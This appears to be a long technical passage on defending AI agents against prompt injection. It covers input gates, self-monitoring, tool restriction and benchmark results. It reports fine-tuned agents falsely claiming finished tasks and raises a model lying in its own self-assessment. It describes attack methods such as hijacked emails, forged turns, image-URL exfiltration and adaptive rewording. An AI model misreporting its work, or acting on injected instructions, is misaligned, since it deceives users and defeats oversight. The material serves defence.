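When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out. The same is true of a gate. A developer can build a reasonable test for misses in six steps:

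1. Collect known cases of what the gate should withhold, and sort them into categories.
2. Ask people who haven't seen the training data to write new phrasings of each case, and check that the meaning is unchanged.
3. Keep these phrasings, and close copies of them, out of the training data.
4. Run the gate on a large set of legitimate inputs and set the threshold to give a fixed false-alarm rate.
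5. Run the gate on the new phrasings and count the misses in each category.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 after every change to the gate or to the inputs it receives.

Suppose the hotel's staff take 60 old cancellations and write five new phrasings of each, for a total of 300. They also collect 2,000 ordinary messages from guests who kept their rooms, and set the threshold so that the gate flags 20 of them, or 1%. After retraining the classifier, they reset the threshold so that the gate still flags 20 of the 2,000.

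| Kind of phrasing | Messages | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other everyday words | 100 | 8 | 6 |
| Indirect, without a clear request | 100 | 32 | 18 |
| Another language | 100 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 42 |

For a miss rate $f$ measured on $n$ messages, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

Before retraining, the gate missed 20% of the messages, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. Afterwards it missed 14%, with a margin of 3.9 points. The improvement may be real even though the two ranges overlap. Both versions read the same messages, so the hotel can check by looking at the ones on which they disagree. Suppose the new version caught 26 messages that the old one missed, and missed 8 that the old one caught. If retraining had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only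 about three times in a thousand.

Most of the improvement came from indirect phrasings. The drop from 20 to 18 in other languages could easily be chance, so the hotel should probably collect more training examples in the languages its guests use.

The margins are somewhat too narrow, because five phrasings of one message aren't independent. In the worst case, the gate treats all five alike, so the hotel has effectively tested only 60 messages and the margin is 10 points. Adding 60 new cancellations would improve the test more than adding five more phrasings of each existing one. The test also needs many legitimate inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, 2,000 of them would produce one false alarm on average, and a developer would need about 40,000 to get 20.

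Counting results by category can reveal a weakness that the total hides. Munirathinam tested the full prompt-shield tool on 30 business documents with reworded injections and 20 without injections. It caught 22 of the 30 and raised 2 false alarms. It caught all 18 attacks in three categories, including data theft, but only 3 of 6 that tried to override instructions and 1 of 6 that tried to extract the system's hidden prompt. Even catching all six attacks in a category would be weak evidence, because that result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 39%.

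The same test included a detector that looks for passages whose style differs from the surrounding text. It had scored perfectly in an earlier evaluation, but it caught none of the new injections, which had the same businesslike tone as the rest of the document.

A few scoring details are easy to get wrong. Some guard models answer a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. A developer should count this as a miss unless the system blocks any input that gets no valid verdict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tracks this failure separately. If the gate also reads retrieved documents, the tester should run each request with and without harmless documents attached. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) calls a changed verdict a flip, and separates flips that correct a mistake from those that introduce one. For tests across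 languages, it helps to know how obviously harmful each request looked before translation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) rates this from 1 to 5, so a tester can avoid blaming the translation for an error on a request that was already ambiguous in English.

### Finding misses after the conversation

A test contains only the phrasings that someone thought of. To find the others, a developer has to look at real conversations that the gate let through, and there are usually too many for people to read.

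In Anthropic's self-assessment, Claude does the first review of a conversation right after it responds. A short added instruction prompts it to name any harm involved, state whether it refused and explain its judgment in one sentence. This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at less than 2%.

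The method seems to work well on unfamiliar material. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic removed all examples of certain harms, such as fraud, from the training data, and Claude still caught at least 80% of the fraud cases. Larger models did much better. Of the four sizes compared, the smallest caught about 16% of the harmful conversations and the largest 96%, both with a 1% false alarm rate.

The 78% catch rate that Zhang and colleagues report for Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, depends on the judgment of a stronger classifier used for comparison. If both that classifier and Claude missed a cleverly worded request, the conversation counts as harmless and the miss doesn't lower the reported rate. The true catch rate could therefore be lower, especially for wording that fools language models in general. 凤凰网 makes the related point that Claude, which learned from a stronger model's assessments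 during training, may have inherited that model's blind spots.

A 1% false-positive rate is also high for a system that checks every conversation. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a million conversations produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. To deal with this, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. If an account has 20 harmless conversations, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is only about one in a thousand. An account with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly reach three. The chance is higher for some harmless accounts, because someone who teaches computer security, for example, will set off false flags repeatedly. Still, grouping makes large-scale misuse easier to find. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic found more than 100,000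 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. A person who asks one well-disguised question is much harder to find this way.

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) objects that the model is reviewing itself. If an attacker has talked Claude into helping, the same model then has to judge the conversation with the attacker's words still in its context. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker was trying to persuade Claude rather than the classifier.

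Models can sometimes recognise attacks that they fall for. Chen and colleagues found that some models detected injections when asked to look for them, but followed the same injections while carrying out a task. The finding is weaker evidence about self-assessment, because the models did the detection as a separate task and hadn't first been persuaded to follow the injections.

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports. Attackers who can see which message triggered a block can keep rewording until one gets through. The method should work better in the background, where attackers get no such signal. Since June, it has found misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so the objection doesn't rule the method out. But neither result shows how often an attacker who knows about the assessment could write a request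 that fools Claude twice.

The objection is stronger when the misconduct is the model's own. A model that deceives its user could also lie in its assessment, and understanding the conversation better would help it do so. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with controls that the model can't influence by what it says. A developer can also have people or an unrelated classifier read a random sample of the conversations that Claude passed. If they find 5 harmful ones in 10,000, the self-assessment is missing roughly 500 in every million it passes.

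## What is lost when an input is withheld

When a gate drops the supplier's hacked email to block the attack, the shop owner's agent also loses the delivery date in it. The cost rule leaves out this loss. The gate also often checks one message or passage without the user's request or the earlier steps of the task, so it withholds harmless text that resembles an attack.

### Task success with and without attacks

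Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, compared Meta's Prompt Guard 2, used as a gate, with four other defences on AgentDojo's 97 everyday tasks. Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier with 86 million parameters that scores every tool result before the agent reads it. When the classifier flags a result, the software replaces the whole result with a one-line notice of the omission and the reason for it.

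Two of the other defences change only the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. Spotlighting puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to follow instructions between the markers. The remaining two train the model. SecAlign++ teaches it to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to a planted instruction. RAISED, the researchers' own method, first has the model solve tasks without any attack, then trains a copy to make nearly the same predictions when the tool results contain an attack.

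The table gives results for Google's Gemma-4-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

| Defence | Gemma: tasks done, no attack | Gemma: tasks done, under attack | Gemma: attack success | Qwen: tasks done, no attack | Qwen: tasks done, under attack | Qwen: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 88.7% | 80.0% | 5.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% | 89.7% | 82.6% | 3.8% |
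| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 89.7% | 85.4% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (gate) | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 88.7% | 58.6% | 2.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 88.7% | 84.2% | 1.9% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 87.3% | 84.1% | 0.9% |

Without an attack, both models completed as many tasks with the gate as without it, and their scores on five other tests of harmless tool use didn't change. Under attack, the gate lowered both models' task completion by about 21 percentage points. False alarms can't explain the drop. The gate correctly identified the injections, but it threw out the useful part of the result with them.

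For Gemma, the gate stopped about 23 attacks per 100 attacked runs, so each attack stopped cost roughly one task. For Qwen, it stopped only 3 per 100, at a cost of about seven tasks each. The gate removed similar amounts of useful material from both models, but Qwen was already resisting most of the attacks. (On a third model, Nvidia's Nemotron, the gate cost 5 points and stopped 6 attacks per 100.)

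If a successful attack does as much harm as 10,000 failed tasks, the gate is still far better for Qwen than no defence. But spotlighting stopped more attacks, let Qwen finish more tasks, and needs only a few extra words in the prompt. On Gemma, spotlighting made things slightly worse, so a developer has to test it on the model they plan to use.

RAISED has the best record across the two models, but it requires retraining the model, which most customers of commercial models can't do. Dhouib and colleagues also claim robustness only against fixed attacks. They tried an automated attacker that adapts to its target, but in most combinations of model and defence it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The test therefore gives little evidence of how a better attacker would do.

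These results suggest a correction to the cost rule. If a hostile item contains as much useful material as a legitimate one, withholding costs $V$ in either case, and the cut-off becomes

$$p > \frac{V}{mL}$$

With $V = 1$ and $mL = 200$, the correction hardly matters, since the cut-off is about 0.5% under both rules. It matters when $mL$ is small. If $m$ is 0.1% and $L$ is 500, the original rule withholds any item with more than a 67% chance of being hostile. The corrected rule lets the model read even an item that is certainly hostile, because the expected harm is only half the value of its contents.

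### Tasks that depend on an outsider's instructions

Some tasks can't succeed unless the agent follows instructions in outside content. When an agent changes a password, for example, the service may email it a code and ask it to enter the code on a page. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, each of which requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing the agent to change its plan along the way. *FIDES*, which counts differently, puts the number at about 20.

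AgentDyn places its attacks where an outsider could plausibly put them. On one web page, the injection is in an advertisement, while the rest of the page contains the download link the user wants. The table shows how three gates affected an agent based on GPT-4o.

| Gate | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
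| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard look very secure in the last column because they let the agent read so little that it is hard to attack. They failed to distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. A newer model didn't help, because they filter inputs before the model receives them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIGuard reduced task success from 72% to 13% when there was no attack.

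Prompt Guard 2 let the helpful instructions through. Task completion rose from 53% to 60%, but that is a difference of only four tasks and is probably chance. Under attack, it lowered completion by about 35 points and stopped only 11 attacks per 100, so roughly three tasks were lost for each attack stopped. Li and colleagues' explanation, which also fits the RAISED results, is that the software discards the entire tool result, which often contains vital information. CaMeL, an isolation method that plans before reading, completed none of the 60 tasks with any model.

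### What a model does with the gap

If the gate drops the supplier's latest email, the agent may stop and report that it can't find a delivery date, ask the owner, or search for another message. It may also guess, perhaps by taking Tuesday from last month's email, and the owner won't learn of the mistake until the delivery arrives on Thursday.

Dhouib and colleagues describe similar behaviour in models after defensive training. One version of Gemma, fine-tuned on fixed answers, left all seven example tasks unfinished. In some cases it asked the user to do the next step. In four it claimed to have finished the task, including one where it reported sending an invitation without reading the verification code. This model could have read the code, so the examples don't measure the effect of withholding. The researchers also chose them to illustrate the problem, not to show how common it is. But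 an agent whose gate has withheld the code can make the same false claim.

Benchmarks usually mark a task as failed whether the agent stops to ask a question or falsely claims success. The agents in AgentDyn stopped to ask for confirmation so often that Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. A real user would much prefer the question to the false claim, so a developer should count false claims of success separately.

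#### Silent removal, a visible notice, or removing one sentence

An agent can ask about a missing email only if it knows that one is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can identify text removed from a document. The models did poorly, and they did worse when there were fewer omissions. Reasoning models often produced reasoning three times as long as the document. Silent gates typically remove one item from many, so their omissions are likely to be hard for a model to detect.

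The likely explanation is that a model uses attention to relate each token to the others, and a gap contains no tokens to attend to. When the researchers put a placeholder at each gap, performance improved substantially.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. The checker can cite a wrong dose in the text, but an omitted allergy leaves it nothing to cite. It can't insert a placeholder either, because that would require already having located the gap. A gate has that information when it withholds an input, so it can mark the gap with almost no extra work.

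By default, the agent should therefore see a notice when an input is withheld. The notice should name the kind of item and its source, such as "one email from the supplier, withheld as a possible attack", without repeating any of the suspect text. With a notice, however, an attacker who can see the agent's replies may learn that the gate withheld something. The agent may also try to fetch the same text another way, so the gate has to cover those routes.

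A notice that an input was withheld doesn't restore its contents. Prompt Guard 2 left a notice in the RAISED tests, and Qwen still lost 21 points. Removing only the suspect sentence, as the DataFilter sanitiser does, would keep the delivery date, but the agent would also read any part of the attack that the sanitiser missed. Models overlook gaps as small as a single deleted sentence, so the sanitiser should mark where it removed text.

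Removing personal data can also remove information the model needs. If a gate deletes the names from "Anna owes Ben £200", the model can't tell who has to pay. Replacing them with consistent labels, such as "Customer A" and "Customer B", hides the names but still shows who owes whom.

Silent removal is reasonable for interchangeable items such as search results, if enough remain. In the clickbait test described earlier, screening only the top ten passages left too few to answer from.

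### Why harmless text gets flagged

A classifier trained to detect attacks can flag harmless questions, such as a programmer asking "Can I ignore this warning?" Attackers often tell models to ignore their instructions, so the word "ignore" is much more common in attacks than in ordinary text, and a classifier can do well in training by treating the word itself as an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that ProtectAI v2, then a leading open detector, gave "ignore" extremely high weight in a similar question and flagged the question.

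The NotInject test set measures this problem with harmless texts that contain trigger words, which are words that rank much higher in attacks than in ordinary text. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words from the list. A language model then wrote 339 texts, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. The table converts the reported accuracy figures for 2024 models into error rates.

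| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless text | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard flagged harmless text that contained trigger words, and it also flagged most harmless text without them. Llama Guard 3 had almost no false alarms but missed most attacks, so a good NotInject score is of little use without the share of attacks caught.

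After an initial round of training, Li and Liu gave their own detector, InjecGuard, every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any flagged token revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and trained the detector again from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), *PIGuard*, presented the method at a conference the following year under the detector's new name.

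Some newer guard models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for two, ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard. Another, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Rules can have the same bias as classifiers. When Munirathinam added a looser matching rule to prompt-shield, false alarms on NotInject rose from 3 to 13, because the rule flags pairs of words such as "show" and "instructions". It would flag a request for instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

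#### The same detectors on tool results

A detector can score well on NotInject and still raise many false alarms inside an agent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without any attack and gave the 339 harmless results to fifteen detectors. PIGuard, which was designed to reduce false alarms, flagged 29.5% of them. It classified the message "Password updated." as an injection with full confidence.

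That message contains no instruction, and its format seems to be the problem. Tool results come as records with named fields, and most detectors were trained on text that looks very different. When Liu removed the field names from another set of results, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of the tool results. A developer therefore needs to measure false alarms on the agent's own tool results.

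Even a perfect classifier would get some cases wrong if it were given only a single text. "Enter the code we have just sent you" is a normal security step if the agent has just asked to change a password, and suspicious if it hasn't. PIGuard can't tell these cases apart, because it processes one text at a time and, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard*, has no mode for conversations.

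### How false alarms add up over a task

Suppose an agent reads 20 tool results per task and the gate wrongly flags 2% of legitimate results. If the errors are independent, the share of tasks that lose at least one legitimate result is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 33\%$$

To bring this below 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.26%, or one result in 390.

Liu's measurements can be used to check the formula. AgentDojo's tasks need 3.5 tool results on average. At PIGuard's false-alarm rate, the formula predicts that 71% of tasks would lose at least one result, and the measured share was 60%. For Prompt Guard 2, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, the predicted and measured shares are both 2.1%. The formula overestimates the share for PIGuard partly because tasks vary in length, and probably also because false alarms cluster. A gate that always flags "Password updated." affects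 fewer tasks than independent errors at the same rate would, but it affects every password change, and retrying doesn't help.

Not every lost result ruins a task. If the agent really needs only 5 of the 20, about 10% of tasks lose something essential.

These losses can outweigh the benefit of a gate that never misses an attack. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack, with $m = 2\%$ and $L = 10{,}000$ as before. Without the gate, the expected loss over 1,000 tasks is 200. The gate prevents that loss but wrongly withholds 400 of the 20,000 legitimate results, a false-alarm rate of 2%. At $V = 1$ each, this creates a loss of 400, twice what the gate prevents. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the loss from false alarms would be 40.

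### Ways to lose less, and what they cost

Raising a detector's threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but it can let most attacks through. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a detector on two collections of attacks, and it flagged 65.2% of the harmless prompts in a held-out part of NotInject. When they raised the threshold of a related detector until it flagged only about 5% of those prompts, it caught 36.9% of the attacks in one collection.

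Adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data worked much better. After training on part of NotInject, the false alarm rate on the rest fell to 0.6%. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 on the same collection of attacks. The false alarm rate would probably be higher on other text, because the training and test examples came from the same source. A developer should collect examples from the product itself, especially technical instructions and discussions of security, which made up more than half of the false alarms that Hashmi and colleagues examined.

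#### A wider view for the gate

The gate can also read the user's request to distinguish expected instructions from unexpected ones. Hashmi and colleagues added checks that compare the request with the email. With the threshold set for few false alarms, F1 on one collection rose from 0.18 to 0.73. On another collection, containing only attacks, the share of attacks caught fell from 12% to 2%, so the checks evidently work much better on some attacks than on others.

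A small detector may perform worse when given the extra text. When Liu gave the user's request to one called Sheltron, its false-alarm rate on customer-service records rose from 4% to 70%, probably because its training hadn't prepared it for this use. Telling Sheltron where the text came from was far more useful. Changing the label from "other" to "tool result" cut false alarms on the same records from 86% to 4%, with almost no downside.

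General language models can use the request without special training. In Liu's two agent tests, two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. But they need a full model call for every tool result, and Horizon-Labs, a small detector trained on text like an agent's tool results, caught 82% and 100% in the same tests. Letting a detector see the request makes sense mainly after a developer has tried one trained on that kind of text.

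#### Asking a person to release an item

A person who knows the supplier can review the withheld email and release it, which recovers the whole item without loosening the gate. In the 20-result example, 1,000 tasks a day would produce 400 false alarms, or almost seven hours of review at a minute each. If the agent is notified of withheld items and requests only the quarter it needs, review takes less than two hours.

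The reviewer should release each item for one task only, because approving the sender would also let in the sender's later emails. Keeping the reviewer attentive is harder. With one attack per 1,000 tasks, even the shorter queue has about 100 harmless items for each hostile one, and a reviewer who has just released 99 harmless items may not read the next one carefully.

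## Restricting what the model can do instead of what it reads

Some hostile emails will get past any gate, and a tired reviewer will release others. Restricting the model's tools limits the damage these emails can do, because it limits the actions the model can take after reading them.

The shop owner's agent has to read the supplier's email and add a delivery to the calendar, but it doesn't need to send anything. If the software gives it only tools for reading email and adding calendar entries, it can't forward invoices, even if the model tries to follow the planted line telling it to.

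The software has to finalize this list before the agent opens the email. If the model could request more tools afterwards, the planted line could lead it to request the one that sends email.

Other tasks do need a dangerous tool. Suppose the owner also wants the agent to confirm the delivery by email. The software can then let the agent write only to the supplier, which stops it from sending invoices to any other address. But the attacker in this example has broken into the supplier's account, and could ask the agent to include the invoices in its reply.

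The software can require approval for such actions. An owner who reads the draft will probably wonder why the invoices are attached. The second layer of the *LivePI* defence requires approval for suspicious actions. Zhao and colleagues found that it interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls on a set of harmless tasks, few enough that a person might still read each request properly.

Restricting a model's tools also reduces how much a developer should withhold. With $V = 1$, $L = 10{,}000$ and $m = 2\%$, a developer following the cost rule withholds any email with more than a 0.5% chance of being hostile. If a tool limit stops 95% of the harmful actions, the expected loss from reading a hostile email falls from 200 to 10, and the cut-off rises to about 9%.

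### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers often use two rules of thumb to decide which tools are dangerous together. The older one comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, who warned against giving an agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

An attacker can put instructions in untrusted content that the agent reads, use the agent's access to private data to get something worth stealing, and receive that data through the agent's ability to send information out. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code, and publish proposed changes, so a single tool supplied all three abilities.

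The third item is easy to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to load an image from a web address, and that address can contain stolen data. A link in the agent's answer can also send data out if the user clicks it. When researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, the companies usually responded by blocking the route the data took. They can't do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers, and Willison advises those users to avoid combining all three items.

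Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security. The complaint is fair where attackers can retry, because if each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's warning and on a similar policy for the Chromium browser. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or through some other reliable check.

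The last property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things. Willison warns about theft, but the agent in the Atlas demonstration sent the user's resignation letter without stealing anything. Meta's rule would have required someone to check the letter before the agent sent it.

Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant.

| Property removed | What the assistant does | What the user gives up |
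|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads email only from trusted senders | Help with everyone else's email |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Runs in a test environment without real data | Almost everything the assistant is for |
| Changing things or communicating externally | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Some speed and independence |

The first of these is a gate, so the rule lets a developer choose between withholding input and restricting tools. A message from the supplier's hacked account would get through the gate, because the shop trusts the supplier.

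An agent's properties can also change partway through a task. For example, an agent can search the web without access to company files, then get access to them after the software has permanently switched off its outside communication. The web pages may have contained an injection, but the agent can no longer send the files to anyone.

Meta doesn't present the rule as a complete defence. The rule doesn't cover lesser harms such as false information in an answer, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It also works poorly for agents that run in the background, where nobody is available to approve their actions.

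### OpenAI's comparison with customer service

OpenAI reached a similar position in March 2026 by comparing prompt injection with social engineering. A company that lets its customer service staff give refunds expects some customers to lie to them. It trains the staff, but it also uses software to cap each customer's refund, which limits the loss even when the staff believe a lie.

OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human employee would need in the agent's position and building them. It says an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Restricting the agent's tools limits the sink, whereas a gate limits the source.

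One of OpenAI's controls, Safe Url, checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says the model already refuses most attacks of this kind, so Safe Url matters only when an attacker has persuaded the model to comply.

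The argument is convincing as a case against relying on gates alone. But many attacks are still crude, and a gate that stops those leaves fewer for the other controls to handle.

Companies also need to distinguish access from permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login lets an agent into a system but doesn't determine which actions it may take there. An accounts assistant may need to log in to the payment system to check an invoice, but that doesn't require permission to make payments.

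### A detector and a tool filter on the same test

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison of the two approaches with their benchmark, *AgentDojo*. They gave a GPT-4o agent either a detector or a tool filter. The detector, from ProtectAI, read every tool result and stopped the agent if it found an injection. With the filter, the model listed the tools it needed for the user's request before reading any outside content, and could use only those.

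| Defence, 2024 | Attack success | Tasks done under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| Detector | About 8% | 21.1% |
| Tool filter | 7.5% | 56.3% |

The two defences stopped about the same share of attacks, but the agent with the tool filter finished more than twice as many tasks. Part of the difference arose because the detector, which had many false alarms, was set up to end the whole task after a single flag.

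The filter did well because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacker wanted the agent to send or change something. It couldn't help when the user's task needed the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the test cases. If all the successful attacks were among those cases, the attacker succeeded in about 44% of them. An attacker who can guess what users will ask for should therefore expect to succeed much more often than the overall rate of 7.5%.

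Like isolation, the filter works less well when the next step depends on the content. Debenedetti and colleagues add that if the user gives the agent several tasks in one session, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait for a task that provides the tools the attack needs. A developer can prevent this by clearing the context between tasks.

#### Results from 2026

The filter still compares well with newer methods. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) rescored the 2024 defences on 76 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. With the tool filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent finished 69.7% of its tasks when there was no attack. With the detector, the figures were 7.9% and 42.1%.

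Shavit also tested a stricter method. A model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes a plan listing the permitted tools, any argument values the request determines, and sometimes the order of the calls. Ordinary software then checks each call against the plan in a few millionths of a second. In one task, the user asks who is invited to a networking event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The plan permits only calendar and contact lookups, so the software blocks the email.

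The full set of checks cut attack success from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged something in 40% of harmless tasks. The rules about order caused the most false alarms. Shavit then dropped those rules and exempted tools that only read the user's own data, reasoning that an attack does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. Fetching a web page wasn't exempt, because the address can carry data out. This version blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks succeed.

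It stops about 2 more attacks per 100 than the tool filter does. If a successful attack does as much harm as 10,000 failed tasks, the extra strictness is worthwhile when more than about one task in 2,500 is attacked. But this assumes an agent as easy to deceive as the 2024 agent whose recorded runs Shavit used. In a small live trial, a current agent didn't fall for any of the attacks even without a defence, so the trial couldn't measure what the checks add.

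A second model can review blocked calls and release some of the harmless ones. Shavit gave the flagged calls to a reasoning model that received the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the content the agent had fetched. The reasoning model released 22% to 25% of the harmless calls and none of the more than 220 harmful ones. Hiding the fetched content is sensible because an injection that misled the agent might also mislead the second model.

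#### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Tests with fixed attacks overstate the protection from gates more than the protection from tool limits. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly improve its injections based only on whether each one worked. PIGuard, the detector that flagged "Password updated.", stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the improved attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls to what the user's request requires, remained effective against the improved ones.

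This is expected, because rewording an injection can change a detector's score but can't add a tool to a list that the software fixed before the agent read anything.

However, the list can only be as narrow as the user's request allows. Ma and colleagues divided requests into those that specify the action and all its details, those that specify the action but leave details to the content the agent reads, and those that leave the action itself to that content. Attacks succeeded far more often in the last group. The list can be very narrow for "Pay Anna £200", but it can rule out almost nothing for "do whatever this email asks". Users often leave out details because they want the agent to work them out, so a developer can't count on narrow requests.

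### How SPILLWAY combines the two approaches

Limiting a model's tools can stop an attack but still leave the user's task undone. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, observe that a model that has read an injection may keep following it after the software blocks its action, and never return to the user's task. Their defence therefore limits where the agent's actions can go and also removes injected text before the model reads it.

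It has three parts:

1. A target check examines every action that sends, pays, shares or changes something. If a recipient or account appears in fetched content but not in the user's request, it must come from a field that a tool reserves for identities, such as an email's sender. The check refuses a target that also appears in free text, such as an email's body, unless one of several fixed rules for delegated tasks covers it.
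2. A sanitiser uses fixed rules to remove text that looks like an instruction to the agent, such as a forged turn of the conversation or a claim that a supplier's bank account has changed. It keeps a record of what it removed.
3. A judge, which is a language model, can reverse some refusals. It has to agree both that the user's request implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action and content. It never gets to consider a target that appears in the removed text.

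Suppose the shop owner asks the agent to answer the supplier's email. The target check allows a reply to the supplier, whose address is in the sender field, but blocks any message to the attacker's address, which appears only in the body. No model makes either decision, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker.

The judge handles requests such as "send the report to the address in the meeting notes", where a legitimate address appears only in free text. The judge is also the reason the sanitiser matters for security. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the sanitiser was not in use, the judge approved a payment to an attacker's account. The sanitiser prevented this by removing the text that contained the account, so the judge never considered it.

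#### Evidence for removing the text as well

Lim and colleagues tested the parts separately with a small model, Qwen3-8B. The target check blocked every action directed at an attacker's target, with or without the sanitiser. Adding the sanitiser raised the share of tasks finished under attack by about 10 percentage points in both the Slack and travel tests, because the agent was no longer diverted by the attacker's instructions.

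Restricting an agent's actions can stop an attack and still leave the user's task unfinished. In a test with forged conversation turns in office tasks, ROPE, a defence that checks where an action's details came from, let only 0.2% of attacks succeed, but the agent finished just 16% of the users' tasks. The agent finished 42% when SPILLWAY removed the forged turns first, and 5% with no defence.

The main comparison used three models, GPT-4o-mini and two from the Qwen family, in each of AgentDojo's four areas, and the table gives averages over the twelve combinations. In these runs, Progent and ROPE used the model under test to set their limits for each task, while DRIFT checked each call against a plan.

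| Defence | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| ProtectAI detector | 33.2% | 23.0% | 6.0% |
| Progent | 43.7% | 37.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 46.0% | 45.3% | 1.6% |
| ROPE | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% |

All four methods that limit the agent's actions stopped more attacks than the detector did and let the agent finish more tasks. No attack succeeded against SPILLWAY in 2,847 runs, and it added less than one model call and half a second per task. Progent and DRIFT usually added several calls.

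The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROPE, which is designed to have a much stronger model set the limits. When Claude Opus 4.8 set them for the GPT-4o-mini agent, ROPE's task success under attack on AgentDojo rose from about 42% to 53%, still below SPILLWAY's 61%.

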